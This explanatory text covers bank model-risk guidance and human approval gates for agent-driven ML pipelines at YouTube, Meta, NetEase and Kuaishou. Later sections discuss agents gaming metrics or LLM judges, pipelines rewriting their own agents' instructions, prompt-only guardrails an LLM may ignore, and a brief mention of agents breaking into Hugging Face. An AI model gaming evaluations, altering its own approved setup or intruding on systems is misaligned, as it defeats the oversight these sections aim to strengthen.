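Suppose a US bank has 2,000 models, including a fraud scorer like the card issuer's. It lists them in a *model inventory*, which covers models in development as well as those in use. If the scorer has 43 versions, a registry would hold an entry for each, while the inventory might have a single entry with the scorer's purpose, owner, known limitations and date of last review.

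The bank then sorts the models into *risk tiers*, which determine how much review each one gets. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, explains which factors should count in judging a model's risk but doesn't prescribe a set of tiers. A model's *materiality* depends on its exposure (how much of the bank's business relies on the output) and its purpose. Models that help the bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally rank higher. Complexity and doubtful assumptions add to the risk. A simple model used to manage a $50 billion mortgage portfolio may still deserve more attention than a complex one that chooses which customers get a marketing email.

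Validators normally review a model before its first use. They have three kinds of work to do:

- They assess its *conceptual soundness*, meaning its design, data and assumptions. For the fraud scorer, they might ask why distance from the previous purchase should indicate fraud, and what the model does with online purchases, which have no shop location.
- In *outcomes analysis*, they compare the model's outputs with what actually happened. Champion-and-challenger tests can supply some of this evidence.
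- They review the *ongoing monitoring*, which checks whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change.

Besides passing or failing a model, validators can approve it for limited use. If the scorer works well for purchases in shops but poorly for online ones, they may approve it only for shop purchases. The bank can also correct a model's output by hand, which bankers call an *overlay*, or send the model back for redevelopment.

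*Revalidation* repeats the review later. The US agencies set no standard interval and say the timing depends on factors such as the model's purpose and how often and how much it changes. A bank that retrains its scorer weekly could validate the retraining procedure instead of each version, and revalidate it when the procedure changes or the results get worse.

### What makes a challenge effective?

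Validation can become a formality like any other gate, so US regulators ask for *effective challenge*, which is critical analysis by people who can get a model changed. In 2011, the Federal Reserve said this depended on incentives, competence and influence. Under the 2026 version of the guidance, challengers need the expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get changes made.

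An engineer on the scorer's own team has the expertise to review it but wants the launch to go ahead. An accountant from another division is independent but may not notice that the newest payments in the holdout have no reliable labels. Review by a skilled outsider doesn't protect anyone if the head of the cards business can ignore the findings.

This kind of review demands more than a sign-off at the end of development. Chiodo and colleagues worried about reviewers who can only halt a process or let it continue. A validator with real authority can ask for better data, a limit on the model's use or a new design while the developers still have time to respond.

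Regulators now put less weight on where validators sit in the organisation. According to the 2026 guidance, the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on how the bank structures its risk management. Management Solutions' *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a consultancy's comparison of the old and new texts, describes this as a shift of emphasis away from organisational independence. A good argument for the shift is that a separate department can write long reports that change nothing. But judging the rigour of a review takes an expert days, whereas an examiner can check a reporting line in minutes. The guidance still warns of conflicts of interest between the groups that develop models and those that validate them.

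When a bank's internal auditors are involved, they evaluate whether the review process is rigorous and effective. They could count how many validations led to a change in the model, or plant faults as in a seeded-fault audit. They would learn very little from counting completed reports.

### The guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, with SR 26-2. The new guidance keeps the review cycle and effective challenge but has a narrower scope and a softer tone. The table draws on Management Solutions' comparison.

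| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | No size threshold | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Models | Quantitative methods based on statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories | Only complex methods; no simple arithmetic or fixed rules |
| First use | After validation | Generally after validation, but earlier in some cases |
| Internal audit | Part of the framework | Has a role if the bank gives it one |
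| Non-compliance | No equivalent statement | Brings no supervisory criticism |

A bank below the $30 billion line may still find the guidance relevant if it relies on many models or unusually complex ones. The change for small banks began in 2025, when the OCC told community banks that its guidance did not require them to validate models every year (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026).

The new definition covers the fraud scorer because it uses statistical methods to turn data into estimates. It excludes a rule that blocks every payment at a particular ticket shop, even if that rule turns away thousands of customers.

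Material models still need thorough oversight. For a model it considers immaterial, a bank may only identify the model, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. Suppose a model sorts customers' complaints by topic so that the right team reads them. If the bank later uses the topics to decide who gets a refund, the model should move up a tier.

The agencies also accept that a bank may have to use a model before validation is complete, for example to meet an urgent business need. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the people affected about them, and add controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring. If fraudsters attacked a new type of instalment loan, the bank could use an unvalidated scorer to decide applications below $500 and send larger ones to staff. The guidance sets no deadline for finishing the validation,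 so the bank would be wise to set an expiry date, as with any emergency exception.

A footnote limits the statement on non-compliance. The agencies can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to "unsafe or unsound practices". They therefore won't criticize a bank just for skipping a recommended validation, but they may still act if the model causes serious losses.

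The agencies' reason is that a practice that suits one bank may be ineffective at another, and fixed requirements encourage banks to produce documents nobody needs. But validators may be worse off without such requirements. A validator who wanted to delay a profitable model could once warn that examiners would object to launching it unvalidated. That warning now carries less weight, so the validator's influence, which effective challenge depends on, has to come from the bank's management.

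### Generative and agentic AI

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because the agencies consider both new and changing quickly. The guidance covers the bank's fraud scorer but not its customer service assistant. The agencies say a bank's ordinary risk management should determine what controls the excluded systems need.

In April the OCC said that the three agencies would "in the near future" ask the public for information on model risk, particularly in banks' use of AI. On 12 June, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* still described the request as planned. The agencies had probably not issued it by 16 November, when the law firm Steptoe published *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), which sets out the regulatory background without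 mentioning the request. The FDIC has published a separate request about its examinations of banks' information technology, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

According to unnamed sources cited by CNA, the OCC and the Federal Reserve had already begun asking banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending and sanctions screening, and to say whether they could switch systems off in an emergency.

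On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for this work, *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title is the US government's new term for artificial intelligence. The framework creates no requirements for banks, but it suggests four risk tiers. A system's tier may depend less on technical sophistication than on the consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has handed over, and how closely people oversee the system (OCC, 2026). In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

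The November framework has a different starting point from April's SR 26-2, under which banks first determine whether a method is complex, and only then how much depends on it. A fixed-rule program that can move customers' money falls outside the April definition but could rank high in the November framework. The November approach seems better suited to agents, because an agent's permissions largely determine how much damage it can do.

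Steptoe also notes that the OCC recognises that one-time validation may be insufficient when a supplier's update or a new prompt can change a system's behaviour. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), another law firm's summary, says that banks may support their governance with a complete inventory and authority to approve systems at "meaningful lifecycle gates". The OCC therefore still considers gates useful, provided that monitoring continues after the last one.

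### A named senior manager in the UK

The UK's counterpart is the Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023), which took effect in May 2024. Its five principles cover model identification and classification, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce the remaining risk. The authority has since updated the statement, so some details may have changed.

The UK and the US differ on which banks their guidance covers. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS6/23* (2023) applies its final principles only to firms with permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. A UK bank without that permission is not covered, however many other models it runs, whereas a small US bank may be covered if its models are complex.

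SS1/23 also requires a named senior manager to be accountable for the whole model risk management framework, according to KYE Protocol's *PRA SS1/23 — Model Risk Management Principles for Banks*, a third-party summary. The US agencies recommend only that banks specify who is responsible for each main activity. Unlike the approver of the card issuer's version 57, the senior manager can hire validators or keep the inventory from growing faster than they can review it.

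### How many validators does a bank need?

If a bank revalidates its 2,000 models every two years, it has 1,000 reviews to do each year. At six person-weeks per review, that is 6,000 person-weeks of work. If each validator works 46 weeks a year, the bank needs about 130 validators.

If the inventory grows by 10% a year, the 200 models added in the first year need 1,200 person-weeks of initial validation, or 26 more people. Those models then join the revalidation schedule, and the next year's new models need initial validation too.

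A backlog builds up quickly even if the inventory doesn't grow. With 100 validators, the bank can complete about 767 reviews a year. After three years, about 700 reviews would be overdue, and a model joining the queue would wait 11 months. Managers who wanted a new model sooner would have a strong incentive to call it urgent and use it unvalidated.

A survey suggests that many banks are still building the system this arithmetic assumes. *One inventory, one lifecycle*, a Moody's study with the trade publication Risk.net, asked banks whether their model governance was mature, meaning that it had a central inventory, defined tiers, independent validation and oversight. Among investment banks, 67% said yes, compared with 58% of retail banks and 52% of commercial banks. These are the banks' own ratings, and Moody's sells advice to banks, but respondents would be more likely to overrate their governance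 than to underrate it. Banks still had fewer AI and machine learning models than other kinds, though 28% of retail banks named them as the fastest-growing.

Tiering reduces the workload. The bank might divide its 2,000 models like this:

| Tier | Models | Review | Person-weeks per review | Person-weeks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 200 | Every year | 10 | 2,000 |
| Medium | 600 | Every three years | 6 | 1,200 |
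| Low | 1,200 | Short yearly check of results and use | 0.5 | 600 |

The total is 3,800 person-weeks, which requires about 83 validators instead of 130. Each high-tier model also gets ten weeks of attention a year, compared with an average of three when the bank treats all models alike.

The saving in review time depends on putting models in the right tier. Developers who want to avoid a ten-week review have a reason to understate a model's importance, or to split one large model into several small ones. If the developers propose the tier, a validator should confirm it.

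### One flaw in many small models

Tiering can also miss an error shared by many low-tier models, even if the bank has classified every model correctly. Suppose 300 of the 1,200 low-tier models use the same table of estimated household incomes. The table's supplier changes its method, and the estimates become 10% too high. Each model now costs the bank an extra $40,000 a year in bad decisions, which is too little to stand out in a half-week check, but the total for all 300 is $12 million a year.

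In SR 26-2, the agencies say sound practice includes assessing *aggregate risk*, the model risk across the bank, as well as the risk of each model. They mention interactions between models, data, assumptions and methods that models share, and anything else that could damage several models at once. They also expect an effective inventory to contain enough information for this assessment. They don't say how to calculate aggregate risk or how much is too much.

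The inventory offers the easiest protection. If each entry lists the model's data sources, the bank can search it to find that 300 models depend on the income table. It can then treat the table as important in its own right and have one team check it after every update. The inventory also shows which models feed others. A low-tier model that feeds a high-tier one should be moved to the higher tier.

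Such a search finds only the dependencies that someone has recorded. To find others, the bank can fully review a small random sample of low-tier models. If it picks 20 of the 1,200, the chance that at least one uses the income table is over 99%. If a validator has only a 50% chance of noticing the fault in each model that uses the table, independently of the others, the chance of finding it is still about 93%. The 20 reviews take 120 person-weeks, which is less than three validators work in a year. The sample would probably miss a fault in only one of the 1,200 models, but that fault costs $40,000.

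Random sampling is thus best at catching the flaws that tiering tends to miss. It fails if the validators all share the developers' mistaken assumption, for instance that the supplier's figures need no checking, because 20 reviews are then hardly better than one.

Generative AI creates shared dependencies of the same kind. The bank might use one supplier's language model to build 60 internal tools that are each too minor to deserve a full review. The OCC's November framework expressly does not require banks to aggregate AI risk, although Morrison Foerster lists concentrations among the topics a bank's internal reports may cover. The bank still has good reason to count the tools, because one update by the supplier could change all 60 at once.

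## Which checkpoints keep working when machines produce the models?

A bank with 130 validators can review about 1,000 models a year, while YouTube's automated research system runs that many experiments in about ten weeks. Few companies could hire enough reviewers to keep up, so those that generate candidate models automatically have had to choose which decisions people still make.

### Who approves what?

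*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how YouTube uses two agents, programs built on a language model, to improve the model that ranks its videos. The Offline Agent runs every five minutes to propose changes to the model, train the changed versions and score them on stored data. Once a day, the Online Agent ranks these candidates, gives live traffic to those at the top of its list, and ends the tests of those that have dropped off the list. The agents run on the order of 100 experiments a week, while engineers used to run one to ten. Engineers supply the initial idea and review the final metrics, so a candidate can reach real viewers before anyone has looked at it.

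The paper lists seven changes to one part of YouTube. Six of them significantly improved the main metric for that part, but only four significantly improved the metric for YouTube as a whole. Engineers who looked only at the local metric would have overrated some of the changes.

NetEase uses AutoLR to improve recommendations in a gaming community app. The system works alone until it has packaged a promising candidate. Engineers then choose which packages get a live test, and a launch review determines whether a candidate is fully released. *AutoLR* reports 1,586 completed evaluations and nine launch reviews. NetEase's archive doesn't fully link the two sets of records, so an auditor couldn't reliably trace a launched model back to the offline test where it first did well.

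In a March 2026 post, Meta describes its Ranking Engineer Agent, which runs experiments on the models that rank advertisements. An engineer confirms the agent's plan and computing budget before work starts, and engineers control which systems it can access. Meta says people also keep "final approvals" but doesn't explain how they make them. With the agent, three engineers produced launch proposals for eight models, work that used to take two engineers per model. Early users made five proposals in the time they once needed for one, so the people who give final approval may have five times as much to read.

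*MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes more fully another Meta system, which worked on the model that suggests searches when someone taps the search bar. In 31 days, the system tested 1,097 candidates and kept 325. Engineers set the objective, redirected the system's search when it stalled, reviewed the final model and ran the live test. In that test, a model combining many of the system's changes increased the number of searches by 0.23%, with a margin of error of 0.15 percentage points.

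Kuaishou, the video company behind A/B Agent, has people help screen ideas near the start of a larger system. According to *AgentX* (2026), agents proposed 374 ideas in three weeks, and 106 passed a review that combined human judgement with automatic checks. The agents launched 100 of these as live experiments, and ten did well enough for full release. Software evaluates each experiment, but if one moderately harms a guardrail metric, people decide whether the gain is large enough to justify an exception.

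| System | Who lets a candidate reach live users? | Who decides on full release? |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | The Online Agent | Engineers review the final metrics |
| AutoLR | Engineers | People, in a launch review |
| Ranking Engineer Agent | Meta doesn't say | People give final approval |
| MLE Agents | Engineers | Engineers |
| AgentX | People review the idea, then agents launch the test | Software gives a verdict, and people review flagged cases |

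*AgenticRecTune* (2026) describes another system that requires human review before a live test begins. All these accounts come from the organisations that built the systems and concern recommendations, search or advertising. A poor video ranking is usually easy to reverse, so YouTube's arrangement may not suit a card issuer or a hospital.

### The KEEP ratchet

AutoLR updates its own baseline without human sign-off. If a candidate's offline score beats the baseline by a set threshold and no protected metric falls too far, the software marks it KEEP, and its code becomes the baseline for later experiments. The software marks candidates with smaller gains PACK, which stores them without changing the baseline, and discards the rest.

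Training the same model twice usually gives slightly different scores, so a lucky run can turn a useless change into the new baseline. Suppose the baseline is 70.0% accurate, scores are typically off by 0.1 points, and the software keeps a change only if it scores at least 0.1 points above the baseline. A useless change happens to score 70.2% and becomes the baseline. The next change is a real improvement of 0.15 points, but it scores 70.15%, so the software discards it. Another useless change then scores 70.3%, and the software keeps it. Recorded accuracy has risen from 70.0% to 70.3%, although the model is no better. *AutoLR* calls this the *KEEP ratchet*.

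The software could measure the baseline again before each comparison, which would stop an old lucky score from blocking real improvements. But the useless code would remain, and if it was slightly harmful, every later candidate would inherit the harm.

AutoLR has an optional rule that raises the threshold when scores are noisy. The rule was off in the configuration that the paper audits, so one run above the threshold was enough for KEEP. About 70 of the 1,586 evaluations ended in KEEP. The paper shows that the ratchet was possible, but NetEase had too few repeat runs of the same candidates to determine how many of the 70 were false wins. The archive also records which threshold applied for only 480 of the evaluations.

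Engineers still choose what enters live tests, so the immediate danger is that the search goes in the wrong direction, not that a bad model is released automatically. The paper recommends repeating a test before any KEEP decision and leaving the baseline unchanged when there is no reliable noise estimate, but it doesn't test either safeguard.

The Meta search system gives a better idea of how common false wins might be. Alongside each round's candidates, it trains a *variance probe*, a run that shows how much scores vary by chance. It keeps a candidate whose error is at least 0.0005 lower than the probe's. Li and colleagues based that threshold on the average difference between earlier probe runs. If such differences follow a bell curve, a useless change would meet the threshold about 21% of the time, and the agent kept 29.6% of all candidates. Many of the 325 may therefore have won by chance.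 Candidates in the same round also share a probe, so one unusually poor probe can make the whole round look good.

Even so, the final model's error was 0.0224 lower than the original's, about 45 times the threshold, and the live test confirmed an improvement. Running each apparent winner a second time against a fresh probe would have cut the false acceptance rate from 21% to about 4.5%, but added about 325 candidate runs to the 1,252 the system completed.

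### Traffic and reviewers run out

Suppose the bank with the chat assistant sets aside a tenth of its traffic for trials, or 1 million requests a day. Detecting a doubling of a 1-in-10,000 failure rate takes 235,000 requests per candidate, so the bank can test about 30 candidates a week. A good chance of seeing a one-in-a-million leak takes 3 million requests per candidate, which limits the bank to about two a week.

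If 300 candidates share the week's trial traffic equally, each gets about 23,000 requests. A candidate that handles all of them without a failure could still fail as often as once in 7,800 requests, or about 1,300 times a day after full release. With ten times as many candidates, this upper limit on each one's failure rate is ten times as high. The smallest difference the bank can detect between two error rates grows only about threefold.

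Customers' total exposure doesn't grow with the number of candidates, because the bank sends 7 million requests a week to unproven models whether there are two candidates or 300. A cap on trial traffic therefore keeps limiting harm even when each trial is too small to reveal much.

Live tests can also block one another. *AgentX* classifies the 268 ideas that failed its first review. Of these, 64.7% failed because they needed a setting that was unavailable, for example because another experiment was already using it. Only 1.2% failed because they were weak or risky. These figures suggest that ideas compete for the test platform, which would soon limit output, although the paper says that adding agents raises output almost linearly because ideas don't compete for a shared resource.

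In the A/B Agent trials at the same company, Jiang and colleagues gave each round 10% of live traffic, plus a control group of the same size. At that size, nine candidates and one shared control group would use all the traffic. With two-day tests, the company could test about 31 candidates a week, but any other experiment would have to overlap with these tests.

Reviewers' time is even scarcer. One person reviewing 1,000 candidate models in a 40-hour week has 2.4 minutes for each, enough to read a summary but not to check the test data behind it. Spending an hour on each would take 25 people. Approvers already miss many faults, and they would probably miss more with only 2.4 minutes per model.

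An unresponsive reviewer can also stop the process. *RecSys Factory* (2026) describes agents that pause at set decision points and send a person an approval card. In one of its 16 pilot runs, the test user never answered the card. According to the paper, 16 runs are too few to estimate how often people approve.

### How each gate holds up

A gate can handle hundreds of candidates a week if each takes few resources to test, if the system that produced them can't influence the evidence, and if repeated attempts don't help bad candidates get through. Automated searches make repeated attempts constantly. If a gate has an independent 95% chance of stopping each bad candidate, at least one of 20 bad candidates will get through 64% of the time.

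The ratings in this table are an analysis, not measurements, and assume several hundred candidates a week.

| Gate | Cost per candidate | Independence from the producer | Resistance to repeated attempts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline test | Low: computing time | Low if the search sees the scores; better if a separate service keeps the labels | Poor on a fixed holdout | Useful for sorting, weak as proof |
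| Registry approval | Almost nothing | High if the producer can't set the approval | High: an unlisted file fails every time | Keeps working as a lock, but detects no faults |
| Shadow run | Moderate: extra computing | High: uses live requests | Good against crashes and delays | Keeps working for faults that need no labels |
| Canary release | High: scarce live traffic | High | Falls as candidates divide the traffic | Keeps limiting exposure, but detects only common, quick faults |
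| Online experiment | Very high: traffic and weeks | High, unless training used the same feedback | Fair: false wins grow with the number of tests | Best evidence of benefit, for a few candidates |
| Sign-off | High: about an hour of skilled work | Low if the producer writes the report | Poor when reviews are rushed | A formality for each of hundreds; useful for a few |
| Rollback | Low until needed | High | Fair: frequent releases make faults harder to trace | Keeps working for reversible harm that someone notices |

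Shadow runs scale better than canary releases because many shadow models can process the same request, but only one model can answer the customer. Running 300 shadow candidates on 1% of requests each takes about three times the computing power of the current model. That may be expensive, but a company can buy computers far more easily than it can find customers. Engineers still need software to compare the results, since nobody can read all the differences between 300 candidates' answers and the current model's.

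Keeping language models away from the measurements makes offline tests harder to falsify. NetEase and Kuaishou both use ordinary code to run evaluations and extract the results, so an agent can't simply invent a score. A search can still overfit the holdout, because the real scores guide it.

Online experiments measure new behaviour by new users, which protects them from that kind of overfitting. But if YouTube runs 100 tests a week, about 90 of the changes are useless, and 2.5% of those win by chance, there will be about two false wins a week. Repeating every winning test would reduce this to about one every four months. A search can also find changes that improve the metric without making users better off. At YouTube, the Online Agent tuned one group of settings using live results alone. In two weeks, it found an improvement that engineers had failed to find in several months. There is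 no reason to expect such a search to protect anything the metrics leave out.

The prompt for YouTube's Online Agent includes a limit on how far one guardrail metric may rise. A language model can fail to follow an instruction, so such a limit is reliable only if ordinary software enforces it too. AutoLR's software rejects any candidate that breaches the limit on a protected metric, no matter how good its main score is.

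Rollback gets harder as releases become more frequent. Suppose the card issuer promotes a new model every day and labels take ten days to arrive. When fraud losses rise, any of the last ten promotions could be responsible. The issuer can go back to the model from before all ten, but it loses the good updates too. It also has to remove the fault from the search's baseline, or the next candidate may contain it again. Meta's search system stores every accepted change separately, which makes a faulty one easier to remove.

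### Testing only the best candidates

A ranked funnel uses tests that need few resources to decide which candidates move on to tests that need more. In a separate Kuaishou study, agents combined ideas from published papers into 214 experiments. Of these, 180 ran to completion, 104 beat a simplified version of the company's model on public data, and 22 went into live tests. Five of the 22 had positive results, and two were fit for release, according to *AgentX*. The company saved a lot of live traffic, but 17 of the 22 candidates tested live had no positive result, despite looking good offline.

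The main weakness of a funnel is that a flawed early score can reject good candidates, and careful review of the finalists can't recover them. Meta's search team first scored models on how well they predicted clicks, which gave too much credit for easy predictions about people going straight to a known destination. Better offline scores didn't reliably lead to better results in real use, and engineers had to replace the measure.

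A company can check its funnel by running live tests on a few randomly chosen rejects. If each round of 22 tests included two rejects, and none of the 20 rejects tested over ten rounds won, up to 14% of all rejects could still be winners. This method is slow, but it gives the engineers evidence about the funnel that they can't get from testing only the favourites.

### Approving changes in batches

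Meta's search team reviewed one accumulated model instead of hundreds of separate changes. A live test of the combined changes also covers how they interact, which matters because changes that look good alone can do harm together, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o.

A batch of changes can be good overall and still contain a harmful one. Suppose 19 changes each raise sales by 0.02% and the twentieth lowers them by 0.1%. If the effects simply add up, the batch raises sales by 0.28% and passes, although it would do better without the twentieth change. Li and colleagues report that some of the steps retained in their final model had made the offline objective worse. The new model also made the page appear more slowly, which the agent didn't account for because its objective measured only prediction quality. The team accepted the slowdown in exchange for the gain in searches.

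Engineers can look for harmful changes by removing one at a time and testing again, but 20 changes require 20 more tests. It's more practical to do this only for changes that affect a protected group, a new input or the model's speed. The live test should have a guardrail metric for every drawback the search didn't penalize.

### Approving the pipeline

The reviewer with 2.4 minutes per candidate could instead spend her 40 hours reviewing the pipeline that produces the candidates. She would examine its objective, test data, protected metrics, and the code that agents are allowed to change. NetEase's engineers already set these conditions for AutoLR. Approving the pipeline resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plans and the card issuer's signed rule for automatic approval, and it has the same weakness, because one mistake affects every candidate.

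The pipeline in use may also differ from the one the reviewer approved. AutoLR's optional noise rule would look reassuring in a design review, but it did nothing in the audited configuration. The reviewer has to approve the actual settings, and the software should not run if the hash of those settings changes.

AgentX makes this harder because it rewrites its own agents' instructions. After a set of runs, software diagnoses what went wrong and proposes new instructions for one agent. It reruns the same tasks with the old and new versions, and adopts the new one if it scores sufficiently higher and a safety check passes. Changing one agent at a time makes the effect easier to trace. But after a few weeks, edits that each looked minor could add up to a pipeline very different from the one people approved.

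The approval of a pipeline could list which automatic edits are allowed and expire after a fixed number of them. Changes to the objective, the test data or the protected metrics should always need a new signature. The reviewer also needs to see some of the output, since a pipeline with sensible rules can still produce bad models. At two hours each, reading five random candidates a week would leave her most of the week to review the pipeline, while reading 20 would fill it.

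### Limiting the rate of releases

If 3.4% of the candidates that pass the automated tests are bad, as in the earlier example, a company that released 300 a week would release about ten bad ones. If it released one a week, it would release a bad one about every 29 weeks. The share of bad releases is the same, but at the slower rate staff have time to notice and reverse each one before the next arrives.

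Releasing models slowly may sacrifice less than it seems to. Li and colleagues found their best model well before their search ended, and the later rounds did not improve on it. Where returns diminish like this, a company can search quickly and still release the results slowly.

A limit on the number of releases doesn't limit how much each release changes. A team that may release once a week can put 300 changes into one model, which brings all the problems of a large batch. The issuer could also limit how many payment decisions may change in a week, and require a longer canary for any release that exceeds the limit. It would still need an emergency procedure for fraud that starts on a Friday night.

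### Letting software review software

Automated reviewers can keep pace with automated producers. In A/B Agent, five language-model judges assess each strategy before deployment, and each strategy also receives an overall score. Jiang and colleagues checked a separate language model's scores against live results. A strategy that had raised the main metric scored higher than one that had lowered it about 87% of the time.

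That is enough to help with sorting. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that passes 80% of the good strategies would pass about 23% of the bad ones. If 100 of 1,000 strategies were good, the judge would pass 80 good ones and about 204 bad ones. The share of good strategies would rise from 10% overall to 28% among those passed, which would save many live tests but is far too low to justify releasing a strategy without one.

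The main danger is that the system producing the work learns to match its judge's preferences. A/B Agent uses its judges' feedback to revise each strategy, then picks the feasible strategy with the highest score. This may improve the strategy, but it may also teach the system to describe strategies more persuasively. Jiang and colleagues sensibly left those internal scores out of their results and used four other models as evaluators. All four rated A/B Agent's strategies above those of the strongest rival, by 0.92 to 1.47 points. Human evaluators gave the same order, but with a lead of only 0.63 points. The smaller lead may reflect how people use the scale, or it may reflect preferences that language models have in common but people don't share.

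An automated reviewer is more useful when it checks something other than the score. AgentX must state before each model experiment how a change should work and what measurement would confirm it. In one case, a new component was meant to control how strongly certain signals passed through the model. The offline score rose slightly, but the training log showed that the component had stayed almost completely shut, so the system did not record the gain. After a one-line correction, the component worked and the improvement was about seven times as large.

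A reviewer that looked only at the score would have accepted the first version. A company can plant such faults to measure how often its automated reviewer catches them, as it would with a human approver. It should use a reviewer whose feedback never reaches the producer, and have people check a sample of the reviewer's approvals.

### Can people keep the deployment decision?

In 2019 the researcher Eric Drexler argued that people can still make deployment decisions when AI development is automated. If he is right, the speed of development is no reason to automate those decisions.

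The recommendation systems support him on one point, which is that the number of deployment decisions doesn't have to grow with the number of candidates and can stay small enough for people to consider each one seriously. The card issuer needs only one fraud scorer at a time, even if its search produces 300 a week. Meta's search team tested 1,097 candidates and sent one combined model to the reported live test. NetEase had nine launch reviews over several months.

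Human review needn't slow development much either. The Meta search took 31 days, and the live test lasted more than a week. A full day of reviewing the finished model would have added less than 3% to the total.

The argument is weaker where development affects the outside world. YouTube's agents test candidates on real viewers, so an automated system already decides on a small deployment before people decide on the large one. If the candidate only changes the order of videos, a cap on traffic may be enough protection. But a candidate that can send money or attack other computers may do serious damage at 1% of traffic, or in a test with no users at all, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. For systems like these, people need to decide what the agents may do during development, as well as what reaches the public.

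People can also lose the ability to make the decision well while still formally making it. When agents choose the finalists, run the tests and write the report, the launch committee can still say no. But its approval may be a formality if it sees only evidence the agents selected. A committee with only nine decisions to make has time to ask for random examples, rerun a test or have an outside team look for faults, though whether it does so depends on the company.

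Companies may not want to keep the decision. *AutoLR* states a long-term goal of extending automation through live tests and full release. Wang and colleagues at YouTube list as a benefit that the system cut engineers' work from between one and ten hours per experiment to none. A company whose rivals release automatically may see even one day of review as a disadvantage. Drexler's argument shows that such a company has a choice, but gives it no reason to choose human review when mistakes do little harm and delays do a lot.
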